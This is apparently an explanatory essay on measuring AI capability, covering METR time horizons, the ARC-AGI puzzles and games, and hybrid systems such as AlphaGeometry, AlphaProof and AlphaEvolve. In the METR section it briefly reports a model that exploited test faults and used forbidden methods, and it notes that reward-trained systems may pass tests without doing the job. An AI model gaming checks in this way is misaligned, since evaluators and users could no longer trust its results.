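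| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the task set from 170 to 228, so GPT-5 has a longer horizon here than on the original tasks. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, so its current figures differ somewhat. The estimate for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the one for Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

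Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth in 2024. At that pace it grows a little over threefold in a year. With the enlarged set, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. (Whether AI as a whole sped up in 2024 is a separate question that needs other measures too.)

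Some of that speed came from the choice of tasks. On the original set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the growth between them look faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The revised doubling time is still within the old estimate's margin of error.

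In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February, and Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too cautious, but did not take the exact number literally because the set contained few tasks that long. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, and METR now warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

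Cheating made the next measurement even harder. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited faults in the tests or used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had run in the same harness. Counting those attempts as failures, as METR usually does, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review the text before publication, but METR reported changing no conclusions as a result.

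In November 2026, METR presented a new set of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the added tasks would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of the tasks models can finish, measured in human working time, doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

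Much of this ability depends on written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model when it had to answer without writing out any steps, and estimated a horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes. This is only loosely comparable with METR's figure, because the 37 benchmarks differed from METR's. The estimate also relies on ten invented benchmarks with longer tasks, on which the researchers assumed the model would score zero.

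### How far to trust the numbers

The human times are the weakest part of the measurement. METR lacked valid timings for 29% of its 228 tasks and used expert estimates instead. The problem is worst for long tasks. Only 31 took 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

Errors in the human times do not necessarily affect the trend. If every task took twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026), found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people, however, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's averages also ignore people who tried and failed, and accounting for them raised the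 horizons by 28% to 47%.

The trend could also be biased if METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger people. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the trend would understate recent growth. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

The same proportional increase in task time can also mean a small or a large increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. The curve is almost flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for the models than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. That makes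 some of the growth after GPT-4 less impressive than it looks on METR's chart, and the growth since early 2025 more impressive. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially.

The choice of subject matters more if the horizon is read as a general measure of ability, because nearly all the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less detailed data to estimate horizons in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model with a one-hour horizon in software could have a horizon of minutes in one field and days in another.

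METR's tasks are also unusually tidy. Each has complete instructions and a clear test of success, and the people whose times were used for comparison had no more background than the models. An employee who has known a project for years might finish a task rated at two hours much faster. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when a person judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

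That weakness is closely related to how reasoning models learn. Tasks with checkable answers are easy to use in both training and benchmarks, so benchmarks made of them tend to favour what models have practised most. METR's November tests included a few tasks without checkable answers. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

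Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated the evaluations designed by Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while the best a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But there are too few of these tasks to fit a trend, so the 3.6-month doubling time may not apply to them. Separate evidence is also needed to establish how longer horizons affect programmers' output.

### Decisions in the physical world

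An agent that controls a robot must use camera images as well as text to decide how to move, and it cannot undo dropping a part the way it could restore an earlier version of a file. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept in a working factory. At that success rate, 40 of every thousand attempts would fail, and someone would have to deal with each failure.

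That robot ran models built for robotics. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. That success rate is far too low for most practical uses, and a simulation leaves out many of the problems that real motors and floors cause. But this is stronger evidence of generality than the factory result, because the same model also writes software and answers questions.

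### Compared with the game programs

Unlike AlphaZero, which needed new weights for each game, an agent built on a language model can take on a new task with only new instructions and tools. It also does not need an exact score while it works, although its training relied heavily on tasks that had one. This partly solves a problem that the game programs left open, which was how to handle a task that differs from the last. But the agent's pre-training may have included something similar to the new task, so benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, test learning from scratch more directly.

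The game programs are more reliable than language-model agents. AlphaZero's search could rely on the exact rules of chess, but an agent has no such rules for a large company's software or a customer's wishes. It has to act and observe the result, which it may misread. The cheating in METR's tests is a related problem, since a system that has learned to earn rewards may find a way to pass the test without doing the job.

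A 50% time horizon is therefore most useful where checking work takes much less time than doing it. If an agent does a week's worth of programming in an afternoon and good tests can show within minutes whether it worked, a company can discard the failures and still save time. But if an expert needs three days to check a week's worth of analysis, and half of the analyses are wrong, the time lost on those could exceed the time saved on the rest.

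## Can current systems learn something new as efficiently as people?

A time horizon measures what a system can do, not how much practice it needed. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a measure of intelligence must account for practice, because a developer with unlimited training data can train a system to almost any level of skill. AlphaGo Zero, for example, needed millions of practice games. A person who reached the same rating after 10,000 games would have learned far more from each game, though the rating would not show it.

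Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. The ARC Prize foundation, which he co-founded, still uses this definition. A program that solves a puzzle because its designer built in the method shows little intelligence by this definition, and so does one that has practised on a million similar puzzles. Other definitions of general intelligence are based on what a system can do, such as how much paid work it can perform.

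### A grid puzzle

Chollet's first test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, came out with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In this made-up puzzle, which is much smaller than most real ones, 0 stands for black, 2 for red and 5 for grey:

```
Example 1           Example 2           Test
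input    output     input    output     input    output
0 2 0    0 0 0      0 0 2    0 0 0      2 0 0    ? ? ?
0 0 0    0 0 0      0 0 0    0 0 2      2 0 0    ? ? ?
0 0 0    0 0 0      0 0 5    0 0 5      0 5 0    ? ? ?
0 0 0    0 2 0      0 0 0    0 0 0      0 0 0    ? ? ?
```

The first example fits several rules, such as "red moves down three rows" and "red moves to the bottom row". The second example rules out both, because red moves down only one row and stops above the grey cell. A rule that fits both examples is that red cells fall until something stops them, while grey cells stay where they are. The test grid has two red cells in one column, which neither example showed. They fall together, so the bottom two cells of the left column become red and the grey cell doesn't move.

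People can solve this example without practice because they already know about objects, falling and obstacles. The real puzzles rely only on this kind of basic knowledge. Each one has its own rule, so memorising the answers to old puzzles doesn't help.

### The first two tests

The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, and they improved little over four years as they grew larger. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024).

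Scores rose once systems could adapt during the test. In test-time training, a program makes variations of a puzzle's examples (by rotating the grids, for instance) and briefly trains on them before it answers. An entry using this method scored 53.5% in the 2024 competition. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports those scores for 100 hidden puzzles, but OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that several models had reached 98.5% by November 2026. Two people who tried the original hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

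ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format, but each puzzle combines several rules. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with about 30 for the earlier ones. At least two untrained members of the public solved each puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the yearly competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026. Competition entries have to run offline, and some combine program search with neural networks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2, which was not restricted to running offline, scored 95.8%.

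### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, see a block slide until it hits a wall, and guess that the block belongs on a square of the same colour. In later levels, players have to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

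*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, 25 of them public. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and it qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. On this basis, the foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person can't solve them all. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

The score depends on the number of actions. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by how many actions they took, and uses roughly the median as a baseline, $h$. A system that finishes in $a$ actions scores

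$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 100%. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline gives 25%, and taking ten times as many gives 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15 for the first, 2/15 for the second and so on up to 5/15. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions on every level, and an agent finishes the first three levels in 20, 40 and 40 actions before getting stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 25%, and its score for the game is (1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 25)/15, or 15%.

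The penalty for extra actions is meant to keep brute force from scoring well. In a 2025 trial competition, the two best entries tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination, and the winner scored 12.58%.

At launch no leading language model scored above 0.5% on the hidden games. Scores then rose very quickly:

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
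| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That matters more than the number of levels it finished, because a system could in principle finish a level by trying every sequence of moves. With five keys, there are almost 10 million possible sequences of ten moves, so a player who needs only a few dozen moves must have worked out some of the rules. Astra wrote these rules down as logical statements in its own shorthand and used them to plan.

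The comparison with people is still not quite fair. Thinking between moves doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason at length before each key press. People can also stop and think, but ARC Prize paid its testers a $5 bonus for each game they solved, however many moves they took. Pressing a key takes a person almost no effort, and trying one to see what happens is often quicker than thinking. Astra may therefore have used fewer actions partly because people had no reason to limit theirs.

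### What the harness remembers

The two columns in the table differ mainly in memory. Under the Standard harness, a model loses its private reasoning after every action and keeps only the notes it wrote in its reply. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) adds that this harness deletes the oldest messages once the history passes 175,000 characters. One frame takes at least 4,096 characters, so the history can hold at most about 42 frames. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses a long history instead of deleting its beginning.

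A model under the Standard harness is like a person who forgets every thought after each move and has to rely on a notepad. The effects can look like poor reasoning. ARC Prize examined 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported the failures as errors of reasoning. OpenAI then examined attempts by the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that much of its confusion came from the harness.

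When OpenAI turned on both memory settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in this result because it sells the service that includes these settings, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect on the hidden games. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored 38.6% with the Standard harness and 98.4% with the Provider Adapter. More reasoning raised the Standard score to 62.7% but barely changed the Provider Adapter score. This would be expected if the model had been repeating much of its earlier reasoning under the Standard harness.

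Evidence from more elaborate harnesses is harder to interpret. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The system has a lasting memory, but it also has tools and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls, so the gain can't be credited to memory alone. The 30% also appears to be the model's official score on hidden games, whereas the 100% is for the public games, which are easier. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program and check that program against what had happened so far. It scored 95.35%, but they reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Public scores are weak evidence in any case, since ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human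 moves.

ARC Prize originally kept harnesses off its official leaderboard because they can contain a lot of human intelligence. In early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The Duke researchers had developed the harness on a small set of games, so a score obtained with it partly measures how well they understood the games.

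That objection doesn't apply to retaining a model's own reasoning, a general setting that OpenAI also uses in its products and that gives no hints about the games. The Provider Adapter score is better for comparing models with people, who kept their memories throughout. The Standard score is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but it also depends on how well a model performs without a kind of memory that its developer may have trained it to use. The choice of score can change the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra under the Standard harness but lower with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

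### Experience before the test

So by late 2026 the best systems learned these games in about as many actions as people, or fewer. The action score doesn't show whether they learn as efficiently as people in Chollet's sense, because his definition also counts experience from before the test and the score does not.

Models may already have trained on puzzles very similar to the ones in the test. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or explaining which colour each number stood for. But the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the colours ARC uses for those numbers. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. A developer can also have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful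 solutions. After a model has trained on millions of these, a hidden test puzzle may no longer be very new to it.

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to train for because its hidden games are designed to differ from the public ones. Developers could still train a model on games they invent, and outsiders can't check whether they did. The model would still have to discover the rules of each hidden game, so its score would still reflect learning. But the score would be more like that of an experienced gamer than that of someone who had never seen a screen.

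The human testers had experience too. They had handled objects for decades, and many had presumably played video games. The difference is in the amount, which is easiest to compare for language. By common estimates, a child has heard or read at most about 100 million words by the age of thirteen. Llama 3's reported 15 trillion training tokens are more than 100,000 times as much. The comparison is rough, because children also learn by looking, touching and asking questions, and a language model's training covers more law and chemistry than any thirteen-year-old knows. Even so, the ARC scores don't suggest that the gap has closed, because they measure learning that happens after that training.

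A few researchers have tried to do without the large body of data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, including the worked examples from the test puzzles but not their answers. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The model solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles, a far higher share than GPT-4o solved of the hidden ones, but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 in 2026. So a system can learn a fair amount from little data if it specialises. These models can only solve grid puzzles, though, and a person can solve such puzzles without practising on 1,000 of them.

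In September 2026, people were still far cheaper learners than AI systems, though the price of a given level of performance may fall quickly. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 to $16 per game attempted, plus the $5 bonus.

### Learning that lasts

People in the study who solved a game typically took about eight minutes. A test this short can't show whether a system would remember anything the following week, so it can't measure continual learning, the ability to learn new skills one after another without losing the old ones.

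The one-weight taxi network shows why this is difficult for neural networks. It learned a weight of 3 for a city where rides cost $3 per kilometre. If it then trains only on fares from a city that charges $5, gradient descent moves the weight to 5, and the network predicts $10 for the $6 ride it used to get right. A larger network can fit the fares of both cities, but training on the second still changes whichever weights reduce the current error, including weights that its predictions for the first city depend on. Mixing in old examples helps, much as replaying stored frames did for DQN, but it requires keeping the old data and training on it again.

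Most deployed language models avoid the problem by keeping their weights fixed, and so do agents built for ARC-AGI-3. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one top-ranked entry in the 2026 competition. As it plays, the agent writes files containing the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and scripts it can reuse. It can still use these files after the model's input fills up and is cleared, but no weights change in response to the test games. The agent scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using a single graphics card.

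Files like these could last for years. They work well for facts that fit into a sentence, such as "the blue key rotates the block". They are less suited to skills that people improve through practice and can't easily put into words, like judging whether a draft will annoy a particular client. The model also has to find and reread the right note each time, which gets harder as it writes more of them. Test-time training does change the weights, but the competition entries that used it were adapting to a set of puzzles, not building up skills over months of varied work.

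ARC-AGI-3 has other limits as a test of learning. ARC Prize itself points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world, and it doesn't regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026), a paper on how to test reasoning, argues that even if a model and a person take equally few actions, they may not have formed the same ideas or revised the same guesses. A more direct test would change something relevant and check whether the reasoning changes with it. For instance, a game could swap what two keys do halfway through and base the score on how soon the player notices.

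Testing for lasting learning would take a different experiment. ARC Prize's testers played about nine games each in a session, so their later games could have benefited from the earlier ones. An agent could play a long series of related games while keeping its files or updating its weights, then return to the first game a month later. If it needed fewer actions on each new game and still remembered the old ones, its learning would have lasted. ARC Prize plans to release its next test in early 2027, but that test will instead measure whether systems can come up with new ideas.

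## Did the schools of AI merge, or did one of them win?

Several systems that did well on ARC-AGI use a neural network to write a program or a set of logical rules, which ordinary software then runs or tests. This could mean that the schools merged over the past decade, since these systems combine learning with explicit rules. It could also mean that neural networks displaced the other schools, since a network now writes the rules that symbolic researchers used to write by hand.

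### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for displacement comes from Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton sees the same sequence of events again and again in the history of AI:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program.
2. The program improves in the short term, which is satisfying.
3. Progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way of further gains.
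4. A breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which uses far more computation for search and learning.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, but too slowly to matter within one project. If the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows less than threefold during a three-year project, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a program. Over twenty years it grows about a thousandfold, and a method that can use all of it outperforms one that relies on human knowledge.

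In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go programs followed the same course twenty years later, with self-play added. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to hidden Markov models, which learn from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another. Deep learning, which uses even less built-in knowledge, later replaced much of that work. In vision, researchers replaced hand-designed features with convolutional networks.

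The winning methods in these examples come from different schools. Deep search belongs to symbolic AI, and hidden Markov models belong to the probabilistic school. Sutton's history therefore supports a claim about computation and hand-built knowledge, but it does not show that neural networks had to beat every other method. Evolutionary search can also use a lot of computation.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He accepted that Sutton's examples were good but argued that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People designed convolutional networks for pictures, and Sutton concedes that vision networks still have convolution and some invariances built in. Later image transformers partly support Sutton, because they have less of this structure built in and learn more of it from data. But people still choose the data, and in Patel's experiments on small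 language models, newer data saved more compute than newer designs did.

Language models fit the essay awkwardly in another way. Sutton wanted agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A model trained on trillions of words of human writing contains a great deal of what people have discovered. It learned this from the text, rather than having it put in by hand or finding it through its own experience.

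The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the lesson and asks how far it extends. Sutton's cases all have a clear measure of success, and in each one a computer could either generate its own practice or learn from plentiful recordings. They are weak evidence about problems that lack both a clear measure of success and a ready source of training material.

### A language model and a geometry engine

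One way to test whether the schools merged is to take a combined system apart. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program for olympiad geometry, joins two parts that are easy to separate, a language model and a symbolic engine (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*). The engine applies rules of geometry to the facts in a problem until it reaches the conclusion or can derive nothing new.

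Suppose a triangle has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. If the engine cannot find a proof, the language model proposes an extra point, such as D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so the engine can prove that the angles are equal. Choosing the point is the hard part because there are infinitely many candidates.

The engine also produced the training data. It derived conclusions from nearly a billion random sets of premises, and the researchers traced each conclusion back to the premises behind it. Any proof that relied on a point not needed to state the theorem gave them an example of a useful construction. They collected 100 million proofs this way without using any human proofs, and about 9 million contained such constructions.

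| System | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Earlier symbolic engine | 7 |
| Engine with algebra added | 14 |
| Engine with algebra and GPT-4's constructions | 15 |
| Engine with algebra and hand-written rules for constructions | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

Without its language model, AlphaGeometry lost 11 of its 25 solutions. The symbolic engine mattered too, since adding algebra doubled the engine's score. GPT-4 solved none of the problems, but it had no training on these proofs, so its result is weak evidence of what AlphaGeometry's own model could do without the engine.

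The neural part helped most on hard problems. On a broader set of 231 problems, which included textbook exercises, the engine with hand-written rules solved 92.2% and AlphaGeometry solved 98.7%.

### AlphaProof and Lean

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, works on other branches of mathematics. Its symbolic part is Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) presents this division of labour as a general remedy for unreliable networks, since Lean, rather than the network, verifies the proofs.

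*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats a proof as a one-player game. The position is whatever remains to be proved, and a move is a Lean command called a tactic. The player loses one point per move, which encourages short proofs. A transformer suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs, and a tree search adapted from AlphaZero tries the tactics out. If a tactic splits the goal into two parts, both need proofs, so the search favours the part that looks harder.

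AlphaProof's transformer first learned from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. The last stage, reinforcement learning, needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still learn by proving or disproving them.

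On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes of search on one of Google's chips and 43.7% with twelve chip-hours. With 500 chip-days per problem, it reached 58.3% by training on variants of each problem. These gains are what Sutton would expect from search and learning. Nobody can measure Lean's contribution by removing it, because without Lean AlphaProof would have no moves to make and no reward.

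Lean can check that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) credits it with "completely eliminating" hallucinations, which is fair only for the proofs. The automatic translator correctly translated 60% of 50 representative IMO problems on its first try, and Lean would accept a valid proof of a mistranslated problem.

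For the 2024 IMO, experts translated the problems by hand. AlphaProof solved three and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved one, for 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each solution and solved neither combinatorics problem.

A year later Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard with a version of Gemini called Deep Think, according to an announcement cited in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026). Deep Think explores several solutions in parallel, and it wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without Lean. This is good evidence for displacement, because a general-purpose language model overtook a specialised hybrid.

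Systems that use Lean improved too. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two that each solved all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, and others that formalised solutions to open problems. Human graders can check a few contest proofs, but checking a long proof of an unsolved problem takes much more work, so automatic checking is still useful. The neural network now does more of the work than it used to, and the symbolic program mainly checks the result.

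### Evolution with a language model

AlphaEvolve combines the evolutionary school's methods with a language model. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains that the user writes a description of the goal, a starting program and a scoring function that AlphaEvolve cannot change. A language model then proposes edits, the function scores each new program, and the model builds on the better ones. Older evolutionary methods often mutated code at random, which usually broke the program. A language model's edits are much more likely to produce a program that runs.

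Google DeepMind (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It rediscovered the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Ernest Davis, who collected examples of AI mistakes with Marcus in 2015, notes that AlphaEvolve uses the same basic idea as FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that had succeeded on only four mathematical problems.

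*CodeEvolve* (2025) used an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve to test whether evolution adds anything to asking a language model many times. One task was to pack circles into a square. With 32 circles, the full method beat AlphaEvolve's result, but repeated prompting and a simpler form of evolution did not. With 26 circles, the simpler form needed more than twice as many attempts to match the full method. Showing the model other solutions to draw on also helped more than refining a single line of descent. Evolutionary researchers have used this technique, called recombination, for decades.

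The fixed evolutionary routine may be easier to replace. In *CVEvolve* (2026), an agent can inspect the data, write its own tests and revise a design repeatedly within each round. Its best program had an error of 0.12 on held-out data, compared with 0.23 for an open-source copy of AlphaEvolve, which follows a fixed sequence of stages. CVEvolve's developers ran this single comparison themselves. If the result holds more widely, it would be a small example of Sutton's pattern, with the model's choices replacing a procedure that people designed.

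One project used all these methods in sequence to study sets that contain a line in every direction, in a number system with finitely many elements. According to Deep Paper, a site that summarises research, AlphaEvolve proposed constructions, Deep Think worked out formulas and proofs, and AlphaProof helped write parts of the argument in Lean.

### Two entries in the ARC competition

The 2026 ARC-AGI-2 system that Frieder describes combines programs with search. Several agents work separately on a puzzle, each writing and testing programs that turn the input grids into the output grids. Another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, using a 176-billion-parameter language model that Frieder compressed to fit on four graphics cards.

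Testing the programs is useful, but *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) warns that a program can reproduce every example and still fail on the test grid. In the falling-cells puzzle described earlier, each of the two examples has one red cell and the test has two, so a program that moves only the first red cell it finds would fit both examples and get the test wrong. Frieder credits the score to many complementary design and training choices, with no "silver bullet" among them.

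AlexNot, by contrast, combines three schools of AI without using a neural network. Nicky Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) as an evolutionary search for short programs that reproduce the examples. Hand-written detectors for basic patterns guide the search, which returns a range of weighted answers to approximate the probabilistic school's methods.

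AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger then combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. IntuitionLabs lists NVARC alone at 27.64%. If both scores come from the same puzzles, AlexNot added about 4 points, so NVARC could probably already solve most of the puzzles that AlexNot can.

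The combination beat either part alone, as would be expected if the schools had merged. But its score of 31.53% is far below Frieder's and the winning 91.25%. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. Their result better supports the claim that symbolic search can help while using few resources than the claim that it can compete with large language models.

### One architecture, several algorithms

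If one school won, its methods should have spread across the separate branches of AI. There is some evidence of this in computer vision. The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* cites an analysis of 20 years of papers from CVPR, a leading conference in that branch, which found "a strong adherence" to the principles in Sutton's essay. The analysis covers research practice in only one branch, so it doesn't show how many branches share a design.

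In 2015 researchers typically used convolutional networks for pictures and recurrent networks for language. Since then the transformer has become the basis of leading systems in several areas, including the speech recogniser Whisper, multimodal language models and the networks in AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof. General-purpose language models can also control a simulated robot, though not reliably. These are prominent examples, and published systems as a whole might be less uniform.

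The shared design is also changing. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes Qwen3.8-27B, an open model in which only 16 of the 64 layers use full attention. The other 48 use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size, much as a recurrent network does. So the branches of AI have converged on neural networks, and older ideas from the neural school have returned.

Today's systems do not use the single algorithm that Domingos hoped in 2015 would unite his five tribes of AI. These were the symbolic, neural, probabilistic and evolutionary schools, and a fifth whose programs judge a new case by its similarity to known ones. Gradient descent trains the network, but Lean's deductions and AlphaEvolve's selection happen in separate programs that exchange text or code with it. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, but it normally has a single set of weights and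 no estimate of how likely other weights are to be right, so it leaves out much of what the probabilistic school cared about.

### Was it a paradigm shift?

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn popularized the term "paradigm shift" in his 1962 book, *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. For Kuhn, a paradigm begins with an achievement so impressive that other researchers take it as a model. They come to share assumptions about which problems matter and what counts as a solution, and most research then solves puzzles within the paradigm. If enough results don't fit, the field may enter a crisis and adopt a rival paradigm.

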